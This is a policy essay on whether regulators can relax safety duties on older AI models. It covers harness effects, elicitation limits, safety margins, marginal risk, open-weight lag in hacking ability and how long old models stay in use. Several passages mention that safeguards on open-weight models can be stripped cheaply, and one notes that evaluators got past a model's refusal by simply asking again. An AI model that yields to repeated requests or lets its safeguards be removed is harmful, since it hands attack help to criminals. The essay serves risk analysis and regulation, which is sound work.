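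Newer models can also write software for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models built programs to guide GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, through four benchmarks. Its accuracy averaged 48.8 per cent without the programs and 76.3 per cent over 57 runs with them, and every one of those runs beat the original score. With the best program, GPT-5.4-mini did better than a much larger model working without one.

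Some of that improvement arguably comes from the builder rather than GPT-5.4-mini. The method works when the builder can turn parts of a problem into ordinary code, which replaces some of the reasoning the model would otherwise have to do. This distinction may matter little to a regulator, because a person could ask a strong hosted model for general problem-solving software, a request that looks harmless, and then run the software with an open-weight model that has no safeguards left.

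If this holds generally, it is a real problem for the premise that risks become better understood as models age. The tools for getting more out of older models improve as the frontier advances, so an older model's abilities could become less certain for a while after it is overtaken. But there is little direct evidence. Published measurements mostly use small models or fairly recent ones, and it's hard to find a study that tests a former leader such as GPT-4 for dangerous abilities using the best software of 2026.

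### How much the test set-up matters

One test result can be a poor guide to what a model can do, even when the model is new. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by exploring. A program called a harness shows the model each game and passes the model's moves back to the game. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the same model's scores with two harnesses.

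With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The other harness kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations, as OpenAI had designed the model to work. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and the run cost about $7,000 less. The difference was larger at lower reasoning settings. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 per cent on the standard harness and 96.7 per cent on the other.

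Astra was new, so this comparison doesn't show that models improve with age. The second harness mostly removed a handicap and gave the model no new knowledge. ARC Prize imposes that handicap on purpose, so that it can compare models from different companies on equal terms. But a test of dangerous capabilities is meant to find the most a model can do, and someone who ran one with the standard harness would have badly underestimated what OpenAI's customers could get from Astra.

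The same thing can happen with a model already on the market. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. This is the company's claim about its own product, though ARC Prize's later results for Astra make it easier to believe.

Differences in set-up can also make an older model look further behind than it is. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. This reduces the gap from 92 points to 55, which is still big. Before relaxing the rules for models that are far enough behind,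 a regulator should at least make sure that both models were given the same test in the same way.

### Whether these gains carry a model past newer ones

Heim and Koessler reply to the objection by accepting that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. But they don't expect these techniques to let a model "skip multiple generations" and match models trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Some of the techniques work better on larger models, so newer models may gain at least as much as older ones.

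The 2023 evidence fits this quite well. On one test, GPT-3.5 with extra software beat GPT-4 without it, a gain of about one generation. This result does not show that GPT-3.5 had become a better model than GPT-4 overall.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that models reach after further training, given the compute used in their original training. This ceiling rises much more consistently with compute than the scores of base models without further training do. A model's original training compute is therefore still a good guide to how capable later work can make it.

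*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) studies software ("harnesses") that helps models do machine-learning engineering. A specialised harness gives a weaker model an advantage, but a stronger model with a basic harness tends to close the gap. The paper suggests that developers now train new models in many of the skills that specialised harnesses used to supply, such as recovering from a failed step. If so, older models have more to gain from these harnesses than new ones do, but the gains mostly help them catch up with what new models already do unaided.

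Most of the impressive comparisons also set an improved small model against an unimproved large one. The owner of the large model can use the new method too, so both models can improve and their ranking changes less than the headline results suggest. When Venkatraman and colleagues applied their method to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, its score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, rose from 37.8 to 59.3 per cent.

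The reply deserves somewhat less confidence now than in 2024. Heim and Koessler wrote just before reasoning models arrived, and Goemans and colleagues say that training after the main run has since become increasingly important and expensive. Models from before that change haven't had this additional training. They add that extra computation during use did little for earlier models, because those models hadn't been trained to use it. This limits how much customers can add to an old hosted model such as GPT-4 by themselves, but anyone with enough computers and skill can try to give an old open-weight model the missing training.

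On balance, Heim and Koessler seem to be right about the ranking, since the evidence so far doesn't show a former leader overtaking models several generations newer across a broad range of tasks. But their reply is about relative capability, and many of the duties at stake exist to prevent harms that depend on a model's absolute capability. Suppose an older model is slightly less skilled than it would need to be to break into a hospital's computers. New software then raises the older model above that level and improves the newest model much more. The older model can now break into the hospital's computers, even though it is still behind the newest model, perhaps by more than before.

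Goemans and colleagues make a similar point when they answer the objection that the base model still limits what extra software can do. They largely grant that the highest capabilities will remain at the frontier, but they worry that more people will be able to do dangerous things as the capabilities available to everyone else rise. So Heim and Koessler's reply is enough if regulation targets the frontier, but if it targets a fixed level of capability, a regulator still needs to know how far the older model is from the dangerous level.

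### Why failing to find a capability doesn't prove its absence

An evaluator who sees a model break into a test system once knows that it can, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given the wrong prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Elicitation is the effort to rule out such errors by the evaluator as the reason for the failure.

Some of the uncertainty is just arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator lets a model attack a test system 100 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate were three per cent, there would be a chance of just under five per cent of seeing no successes at all (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). So the evaluator can be fairly confident that the rate is below about three per cent. But an attacker who makes 160 independent attempts at a success rate of three per cent has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. (The method that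 improved Qwen3-4B's scores used 160 attempts per question.)

A model's low success rate is more reassuring in biology than in hacking. A hacker can often tell within seconds whether an attack has worked, and then try again. Someone following bad instructions for growing a virus may lose weeks before finding out they are wrong, and each attempt uses up materials.

Evaluators can learn more from their tests by recording whether the model ever succeeds, as well as how often. Venkatraman and colleagues tested a method that combines a model's attempts at a problem. They found that its score moved towards the share of problems for which at least one of the model's solutions was right, and that this share acted as a ceiling. If a model has never solved a problem in thousands of attempts, combining more of its attempts probably won't help much, though new tools, new data or further training still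 could.

The harder difficulty is that nobody can test a model with software that doesn't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues call the absolute limit of what a model can do "an increasingly elusive target". They say developers are turning to the narrower question of what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. For instance, an evaluator could try to find out what a skilled programmer with $20,000 and three months can make the model do. People can answer this question, but the answer goes out of date when better software appears or computing gets cheaper. Goemans and colleagues also accept that developers may still not anticipate everything users will manage to do. Regulators can partly deal with this by repeating the assessment, as discussed under "How to decide when to relax".

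### What a safety margin would have to cover

Because tests can miss things, a regulator might relax a duty only if the model falls well short of the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues suggest such a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the capability level currently considered hazardous. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for future improvements with a roughly tenfold margin in training compute.

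A tenfold margin would cover the gain from a typical technique in Davidson and colleagues' review, but some techniques gave gains of more than 20-fold, and people can combine techniques. In one case, researchers trained a model further on carefully cleaned scientific papers, had it solve each problem many times, and took the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the combined gain was more than 2,000-fold on two mathematics tests but only more than sixfold on two broader science and mathematics tests. They warn that some of their estimates for this case look implausibly high. Still, the spread suggests that a single margin for general capability would be far too small for some narrow skills and unnecessarily large for others. It would be better to set a separate margin for each danger, measured by what the model can do.

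The margin also depends on who is able to improve the model.

| Source of later gains | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| More computation at use | Customers can buy it; the provider can limit it and may notice unusual use | Anyone with enough computers, unseen by the developer |
| Better surrounding software | Customers can build it; the provider can still block particular requests | Anyone, unseen by the developer |
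| Further training | The provider, and customers if the provider allows it | Anyone with enough computers and skill |
| Special data or equipment | Whoever holds it, through the provider's service | Whoever holds it, in private |

For a hosted model, the margin has to last only until the provider or regulator notices a problem and restores the safeguard. For an open-weight model, it has to last as long as people keep using the copies and allow for further training on dangerous material. However, outside researchers can also do all these things to an open-weight model, so they may find its limits sooner than a hosted model's.

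A hypothetical example shows how a margin might work. A regulator considers a model dangerous once it can complete 50 per cent of a set of realistic hacking tasks. With the best software available today, an older hosted model completes ten per cent. Over the past two years, better software has added at most 15 points a year to the scores of similar models, and the evaluators think their tests could be off by ten points. Allowing for both, the model could reach 35 per cent within a year, so the regulator could reasonably relax a safeguard for a year. If the model completed 30 per cent today, the same calculation would give 55 per cent, so the safeguard should stay.

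In this calculation the model's age matters only because evaluators have a longer record from which to estimate the yearly gain. The model's distance from the dangerous level matters much more. A chatbot from 2023 that fails at every stage of a hacking test allows a very large margin, while a model already close to the dangerous level has almost none, however many better models have come out since.

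## Whether newer models and better defences make older ones less dangerous

People who agree about what an older model can do may still disagree about how much danger it adds. One argument for relaxing regulation is that an older model adds no danger once people can get a better one. Another is that by then hospitals, banks and laboratories have learned to withstand what it can do. People often make the two arguments together, but they need different evidence, and either can be true of a model when the other is false.

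### What a model adds to the risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Anderljung and colleagues judge dangerous capabilities by their marginal risk, and they note that OpenAI did the same when it assessed GPT-4.

For an older model, the regulator's question is slightly different. The model is already out, so nobody is deciding whether it should exist. The regulator needs to know what would change if a duty went away:

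added risk = expected harm with the duty relaxed − expected harm with the duty in force

Suppose a provider's filter stops an old hosted model from helping with malware, and that without the filter, 100 more people a year would use the model in a successful attack. If 95 of them would otherwise have succeeded with some other model, removing the filter adds five attacks a year. If none of them had an alternative, it adds 100, even though the old model is equally capable in both cases.

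The argument for relaxing regulation is right that alternatives matter. But an alternative only counts if the same person can get it and use it for the same purpose, and benchmark rankings don't measure that.

### When the weaker model is the better tool

Suppose a criminal who wants to break into company networks can choose between two models. A new hosted model would succeed in 60 attacks out of 100 without its safeguards, but they block 98 per cent of such requests. An older open-weight model would succeed in only 20 out of 100, but the criminal has removed its safeguards. One hundred attempts would produce about one successful break-in with the new model (60 per cent of two) and 20 with the old one.

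The weaker model is the better tool here if the new one lets through fewer than a third of the criminal's requests. The calculation is crude, because someone who finds a way past the safeguards can often use it again. It also leaves out the advantage of having no provider to monitor the open-weight model's use or close the account.

Both halves of the example are realistic. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that a small team with access to a model's weights can remove some safeguards cheaply, though they add that people also get round the safeguards on hosted models with clever prompts. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

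A joint British and American test from July 2026 shows how easily a comparison of capabilities can mislead. The two governments' institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes this benchmark as a measure of whether a model can develop a complete attack from a given security flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, against 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3. The American models reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

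That's a big gap, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to find out the most they could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 had safeguards too, but they did not stop it from helping with any of this. The 44-point difference therefore applies to a government agency with special access, but probably not to a criminal who can only buy the public version.

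Price can also favour the weaker model. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so about 70 DeepSeek runs cost as much as one Opus run. But extra attempts only help if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network.

The argument from alternatives works well in some cases. Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023, scores 113 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, also open-weight, scores almost 152. It's hard to think of an attack for which a criminal with access to both would need Llama 2, except perhaps on a computer that can't run the newer model, and there are newer small models too. The marginal risk of Llama 2 is probably about as close to zero as that of any capable model.

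For an older hosted model, the alternative that matters is the best one without working safeguards, which is usually an open-weight model. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a hosted model released in November 2025, scores more than three points above GPT-5. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released five months later on 20 April 2026, scores slightly higher than GPT-5. Of the two, only Kimi K2.6 has much bearing on whether GPT-5's filters still stop anyone, and a regulator would still have to check that it matches GPT-5 at the dangerous task in question.

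A regulator that counts filtered models as alternatives can also end up letting every provider remove its filter. Suppose two hosted models are equally capable and both refuse to help with malware. The regulator lets the first provider drop its filter, wrongly reasoning that criminals could get the same help from the second model. The second provider then asks for the same treatment, and can correctly argue that the first model now provides that help.

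### The moving baseline

A more general objection is that the baseline for measuring marginal risk keeps moving. If a regulator compares each model only with what came just before it, total risk can grow a great deal even though each increase looks small.

Suppose each new leading model raises the yearly risk of a serious attack by nine per cent, and the regulator treats any increase under ten per cent as negligible. The regulator would then approve every model. Epoch AI's index had 17 changes of leader up to June 2026, and 17 such increases would multiply the risk by more than four (1.09^17 ≈ 4.3). The nine per cent figure is invented, but any small increase has the same effect if it is repeated often enough.

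The problem is worse for older models, because their marginal risk falls as other models improve, even though nobody has become any safer. At the extreme, if 50 open-weight models could all help a novice make a pathogen, each one's marginal risk would be roughly zero, since anyone denied one could use another, but the world would still be much more dangerous than it was before the first one was released.

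One reply is that a regulator could fix the baseline at a date, comparing every model with what people could do at the end of 2022 using search engines and textbooks, before chatbots were common. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came close to this, since its comparison group had the internet but no language models. If the researchers had given that group the previous year's models, they could have found no difference between the groups even if both generations of models helped a great deal.

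A fixed baseline shows how much the risk has grown, but not whether a particular filter is worth keeping. To decide that, the regulator has to look at the alternatives available now. In the example with 50 open-weight models, a filter on one more hosted model would stop almost nobody, however much the risk had grown since 2022. The regulator still needs the fixed baseline to know how much protection people need from other sources once the filter has stopped working.

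Anderljung and colleagues discuss another kind of baseline in their appendix. A regulator could identify the most capable models that evaluators have shown to lack dangerous capabilities, and exempt any model it expects to perform worse. This baseline moves when someone produces evidence of safety, so a new release alone doesn't move it. Newer models can also legitimately support the case for relaxing regulation. If a 2026 model is found to be unable to help with a pathogen, a weaker model from 2023 probably can't either.

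They see a difficulty with it, because one model can beat another in most respects and still lack a skill that the other gets from better data or a better algorithm. There's also nothing to exempt if the best models are themselves dangerous. If every recent model can write working attacks on browsers, the regulator can't infer whether GPT-4 can too from the fact that they all outperform it.

### How capabilities spread

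The second argument for relaxing regulation concerns society's defences. It depends on Toner's adaptation buffer, the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and the point at which such models are cheap enough for almost anyone to get one.

Bernardi and colleagues cite Pilz, Heim and Brown, who observed in 2023 that the cost of training a model to a given level had fallen for a decade because of better algorithms and hardware. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues also quote an estimate that 29 organisations had by 2024 trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

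Most people don't need to train a model, because they can download one that somebody else has trained. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an analysis from August 2025, which found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model on request, and a week later the weights were online.

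Bernardi and colleagues, like Toner, conclude that controlling who has a particular capability becomes less practical each year. They therefore want governments to put more effort into adaptation, which means accepting that a capability will spread and reducing the harm from it.

### How long the buffer lasts

The best available measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average difference in scores was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

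This method favours open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times with resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least five per cent of these recalculations. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. It gives two more reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest.

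AISI tested the hacking ability of two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks that ranged from the level of a data analyst with little security knowledge to that of an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that simulation as a model released almost seven months before it.

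The institute summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro arguably falls outside that range, because on the simulated network it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not led the field at the time. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier to attack than well-protected real ones. AISI says its results allow no conclusions about capabilities other than hacking.

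Later results don't suggest that the lag has shrunk further. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the next version, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier.

| Skill | Source | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (6 on the stricter test) |
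| Hacking | AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

An average can hide a capability that spreads much faster. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's hacking index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit-building, according to its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. That put it ahead of two leading American models, so there was hardly any lag on this test. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 came in behind the same two models.

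A commercial test from November 2026 offers some support for the same conclusion. The Israeli security firm A Security built web applications with hidden flaws and had seven models look for them as part of its own attack software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, the best result, and that GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. But the firm tested no Anthropic model, and its software may suit some models better than others.

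Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, similarly criticises the official figures because both Epoch AI and the American institute, CAISI, test models with simple standard software, although developers train their models to work inside much more elaborate programs. Nobody knows exactly how the lag would change if every model ran with the software that suits it best.

On any of these figures, the buffer is well under a year for most of what anyone has measured. A hosted model released two years ago has probably had an open-weight equal for more than a year, at least in general ability. So a regulator can't assume that the buffer hasn't ended, and it has to find out whether anyone used it.

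### What defenders can do in that time

Bernardi and colleagues trace the path from a capability to its effects in stages: someone builds the capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Filters and access limits work on the first two stages. The later stages leave room for three kinds of adaptation, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff:

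- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company could keep the names and contact details of its staff off the internet, for instance.
- Defence makes the use less likely to succeed. Staff learn to recognise fake emails, and nobody can open the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success. If the thieves were after weapon designs, the company could have left false documents among the real ones.

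None of these measures depends on which model wrote the emails. A company that adopts them is safer from emails written by a 2023 model or by next year's, though perhaps not equally.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of three steps: identifying the risk, choosing a response, and putting it into practice and checking whether it worked. Evaluations of frontier models help with the first step by giving early warning. The third step is the slow one, and they give the example of smoking, where effective measures came decades after the harm was widely understood.

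Adaptation ought to be fastest in software. Schneier (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the browser Firefox received fixes in April 2026 for 271 security flaws that its maker, Mozilla, had found with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The buffer is meant for this kind of repair. Any weaker model that could have found some of those flaws is now less dangerous to people who have installed the update. If this happens often enough, an older model could become almost useless against well-maintained software, because defenders will already have fixed every flaw it can find.

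But fixing a flaw only protects people who install the fix. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after shipping the fix, to protect users who are slow to update. This suggests how long Mozilla thinks the slowest users may need, though it doesn't measure how long updating takes. Browsers are among the easiest software to update, yet several months is roughly as long as AISI's entire four-to-seven-month buffer.

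Repairs can even help attackers. The code for a Firefox fix becomes public before users receive the fix, so anyone who reads the change can work out what was wrong. An October 2026 report by Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, without having to discover the flaws itself. GLM-5.3 will still be able to do this when much better models exist, for as long as fixes are public before users have them. Mozilla could remove much of the danger by closing the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would also protect users from newer models.

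Organisations with older equipment move more slowly than browser makers. Papadatos, a critic of open release, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Defenders do get some benefit from open-weight models, though. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026.

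People working on defences against biological misuse have had longer to prepare, at least on paper. In 2025 Toner considered the buffer for helping novices create known pathogens to be already under way. She suggested measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, similar to the rules in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which lasted only until January 2025. A regulator who had relaxed a model's biology filter in 2024 because of those rules would have had to reconsider within about a year, since a defence that depends on a policy can end when the policy does. Her other measures would take widely varying amounts of time. A government can buy protective equipment within months, but nobody yet has a universal flu vaccine.

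The buffer can be lengthened at either end. One way is to delay the spread of a capability, and Toner favours moderate friction of this kind. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, while giving selected security partners early access. Two weeks adds between seven and 12 per cent to a buffer of four to seven months. The other way is to forecast a dangerous capability before any model has it, so that work on defences can start sooner. This could add much more time, if the forecasts are good and somebody acts on them.

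### Whether resilience can replace restrictions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor think governments should put most of their effort into defences. In *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they proposed that the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI should be resilience, by which they mean a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

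They start from the same lag figures. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that if restricting access gains only a few months, the urgent priority is to prepare for when it stops working. A much longer delay would require a government to control open-weight releases and access to capable hosted models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They also worry about relying on a single barrier, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could make it ineffective when nothing else was ready.

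They support this with the history of software security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download fuzzers, they became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better and have full access to them. Anderljung and colleagues also thought automated flaw-finding might eventually favour defence, as long as defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

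Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the history isn't entirely comforting. They recall a period when teenagers could knock major websites offline, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI. They also don't reject every limit on access, and think that well-run testing before release could give defenders more time.

The main weakness of the resilience position is that governments and others may not carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Restricting a model takes one decision about a few companies, while resilience needs money from legislators, cooperation between agencies and work by thousands of hospitals and utilities. Narayanan and Kapoor still listed better screening of synthetic DNA as something to be done. Their argument therefore gives a regulator good reason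 to doubt that old filters achieve much, but no evidence that the defences meant to replace them exist.

Toner wants much the same investment but worries that it may come too late. If AI progress is very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She says the buffer could fail in two ways even for a single threat. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer for the new capability. Or changing how the operators of critical infrastructure handle security might prove extremely difficult.

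They also differ about forecasting. Toner wants better predictions of dangerous capabilities because they make the buffer longer. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, warn against "the false comfort of prediction" and prefer institutions that can react to surprises. A regulator considering whether to relax the rules for an older model has an easier job than predicting capabilities or reacting to surprises, because the model already exists. The regulator can, for example, have somebody try the model on a copy of a hospital's systems instead of predicting what it could do to them.

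The same goes for other threats. If the worry is that an old model can write attacks on browsers, evaluators can test those attacks on the current version and find out how many people still use earlier ones. If the worry is pathogens, trusted experts can try to obtain the materials and see who stops them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar. The results could easily differ for a single model. If its browser attacks all fail but DNA suppliers ship whatever the experts order, the regulator could relax the safeguard against hacking but should keep the one against biological weapons. Evaluators don't need the model's release date to run these checks and can't predict the results from it.

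## How older models stay in use and cause harm

The main argument against relaxing regulation is that people still use older models, and this use can cause harm. A model can be years behind on every benchmark and still have millions of users, and the existence of a better model doesn't help anyone the older one harms. The strength of this argument depends on how much older models are used, what harm they do, and whether the duties on frontier models would have prevented it.

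### Why old models don't disappear

A developer can do little to withdraw an open-weight model. In August 2024, for example, Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator whose weights it had published, but other people uploaded copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were among the ten most downloaded models uploaded in the final year of that period, and together they accounted for 3.5 per cent of the downloads.

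Many people download a compressed or converted copy of a model instead of the original file. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that make such copies accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. Each conversion creates another copy outside the developer's control. People also make add-ons that work only with a particular model, so anyone who wants an add-on for an old model needs that model too.

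The provider of a hosted model can switch it off, but its customers have reasons to want it kept. Researchers have to move their work to a successor, whose results may not be comparable, and validate everything again, as Trišović (2026) describes in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*. Companies that build products on a model face much the same work. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only about 36 per cent of the applications on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, used more than one model in the latest month.

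OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers a limited transition period to organisations whose work relies on an earlier model. Habit also leads customers to want older models kept available. In November 2026, a customer asked OpenAI on its community forum to keep two old speech models because "familiar voices matter".

Even so, companies do switch off the models they host. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, and it gave 61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The dates below are for API access, which often lasts longer than chatbot access.

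| Model | Release | API shutdown | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 32 |

The GPT-4o date comes from the title of a thread on OpenAI's forum. A developer's schedule may not cover every customer. Anthropic, for example, tells people who use its models through a cloud platform to check that platform's dates.

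On the strict test described earlier, newer models had clearly overtaken GPT-5 by April 2026. If a regulator had relaxed the duties on GPT-5 then, the change would have applied for only about eight months before the model was shut down. An open-weight model has no shutdown date, so the effects of the decision would last for as long as people kept copies.

### How much use old models get

Download counts, the obvious measure of continued use, can overstate or understate it. Longpre and colleagues found that raw counts are skewed towards models from before 2023, largely because automated software keeps downloading them. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running models, download a small old model called OPT-125M each time they run. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a company can also download a model once and then run it on its own computers without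 appearing in the figures again.

To deal with automated downloads, Longpre and colleagues count a download only if the model is less than a year old. This makes sense for tracking popularity, but it also excludes all genuine use of older models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 appears in their list for the latest year only because copies of it had new upload dates.

Other measures suggest that most users move on quickly. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the site's 1,000 most popular models changed from one snapshot to the next. On OpenRouter, only 35 per cent of the ten models on which customers spent the most were still in the top ten 12 weeks later. Not everyone leaves, though. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found that some groups of early users stay with a model far longer than those who arrive later. (They work for OpenRouter and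 one of Silicon Valley's large investment firms, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.)

Whether an older model still seems to be in use depends on the measure, as Meta's Llama models show. Lambert and Brand report that, among each month's ten most used open models on OpenRouter, Llama's share of use fell from 37 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later, when no Llama model made the top ten. Yet hobbyists and researchers kept building on Llama after most paying customers had left. In February 2026, it was still the base for 11 per cent of new model variants, even though Meta had released few new models in the previous year.

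*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about the models people keep installed. Ollama is free software for running downloaded models, and it has no password protection of its own. Every day for a year, the researchers scanned the public internet for Ollama servers that accepted requests from anyone. They found 10,473 on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. Llama 3, released in April 2024, and a model from the French company Mistral appeared on at least one server on 360 of the 362 days with data.

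Owners rarely updated these servers. Xu and colleagues followed five security flaws in Ollama and found that at most 2.9 per cent of the affected addresses had moved to a fixed version by the end of the study. Between 30 and 65 per cent had disappeared, and new servers with old software kept appearing. Someone who doesn't install a security fix probably doesn't replace a working model either, although the study didn't test that. The study also covers only people careless enough to leave a server open, and a model on a server's list may be unused.

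If a careless owner leaves a server open, anyone who finds it can run its model without an account and without a provider watching.

Trišović followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them, separating papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use of the 2019 models peaked about four years after release, and use of the 2023 models after a year and a half. Scientists could have run open-weight models indefinitely, but there was little difference between how long they kept using those and how long they kept using other models. So a model can remain available long after most people have lost interest in it.

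Biomedicine seems slower to switch models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of models in papers, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 made up 57 per cent of them. A third of the 172 papers that cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it. Journals take months to publish, so this partly reflects work done earlier.

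Based on these figures, a regulator could reasonably expect fewer people to be exposed to a model after newer ones overtake it. But the harm may not fall in proportion, because the people who keep using it may be the most vulnerable users or the ones with the worst intentions.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image of an identifiable person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examines where the tools for making deepfakes come from. It found 34,439 model variants that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022.

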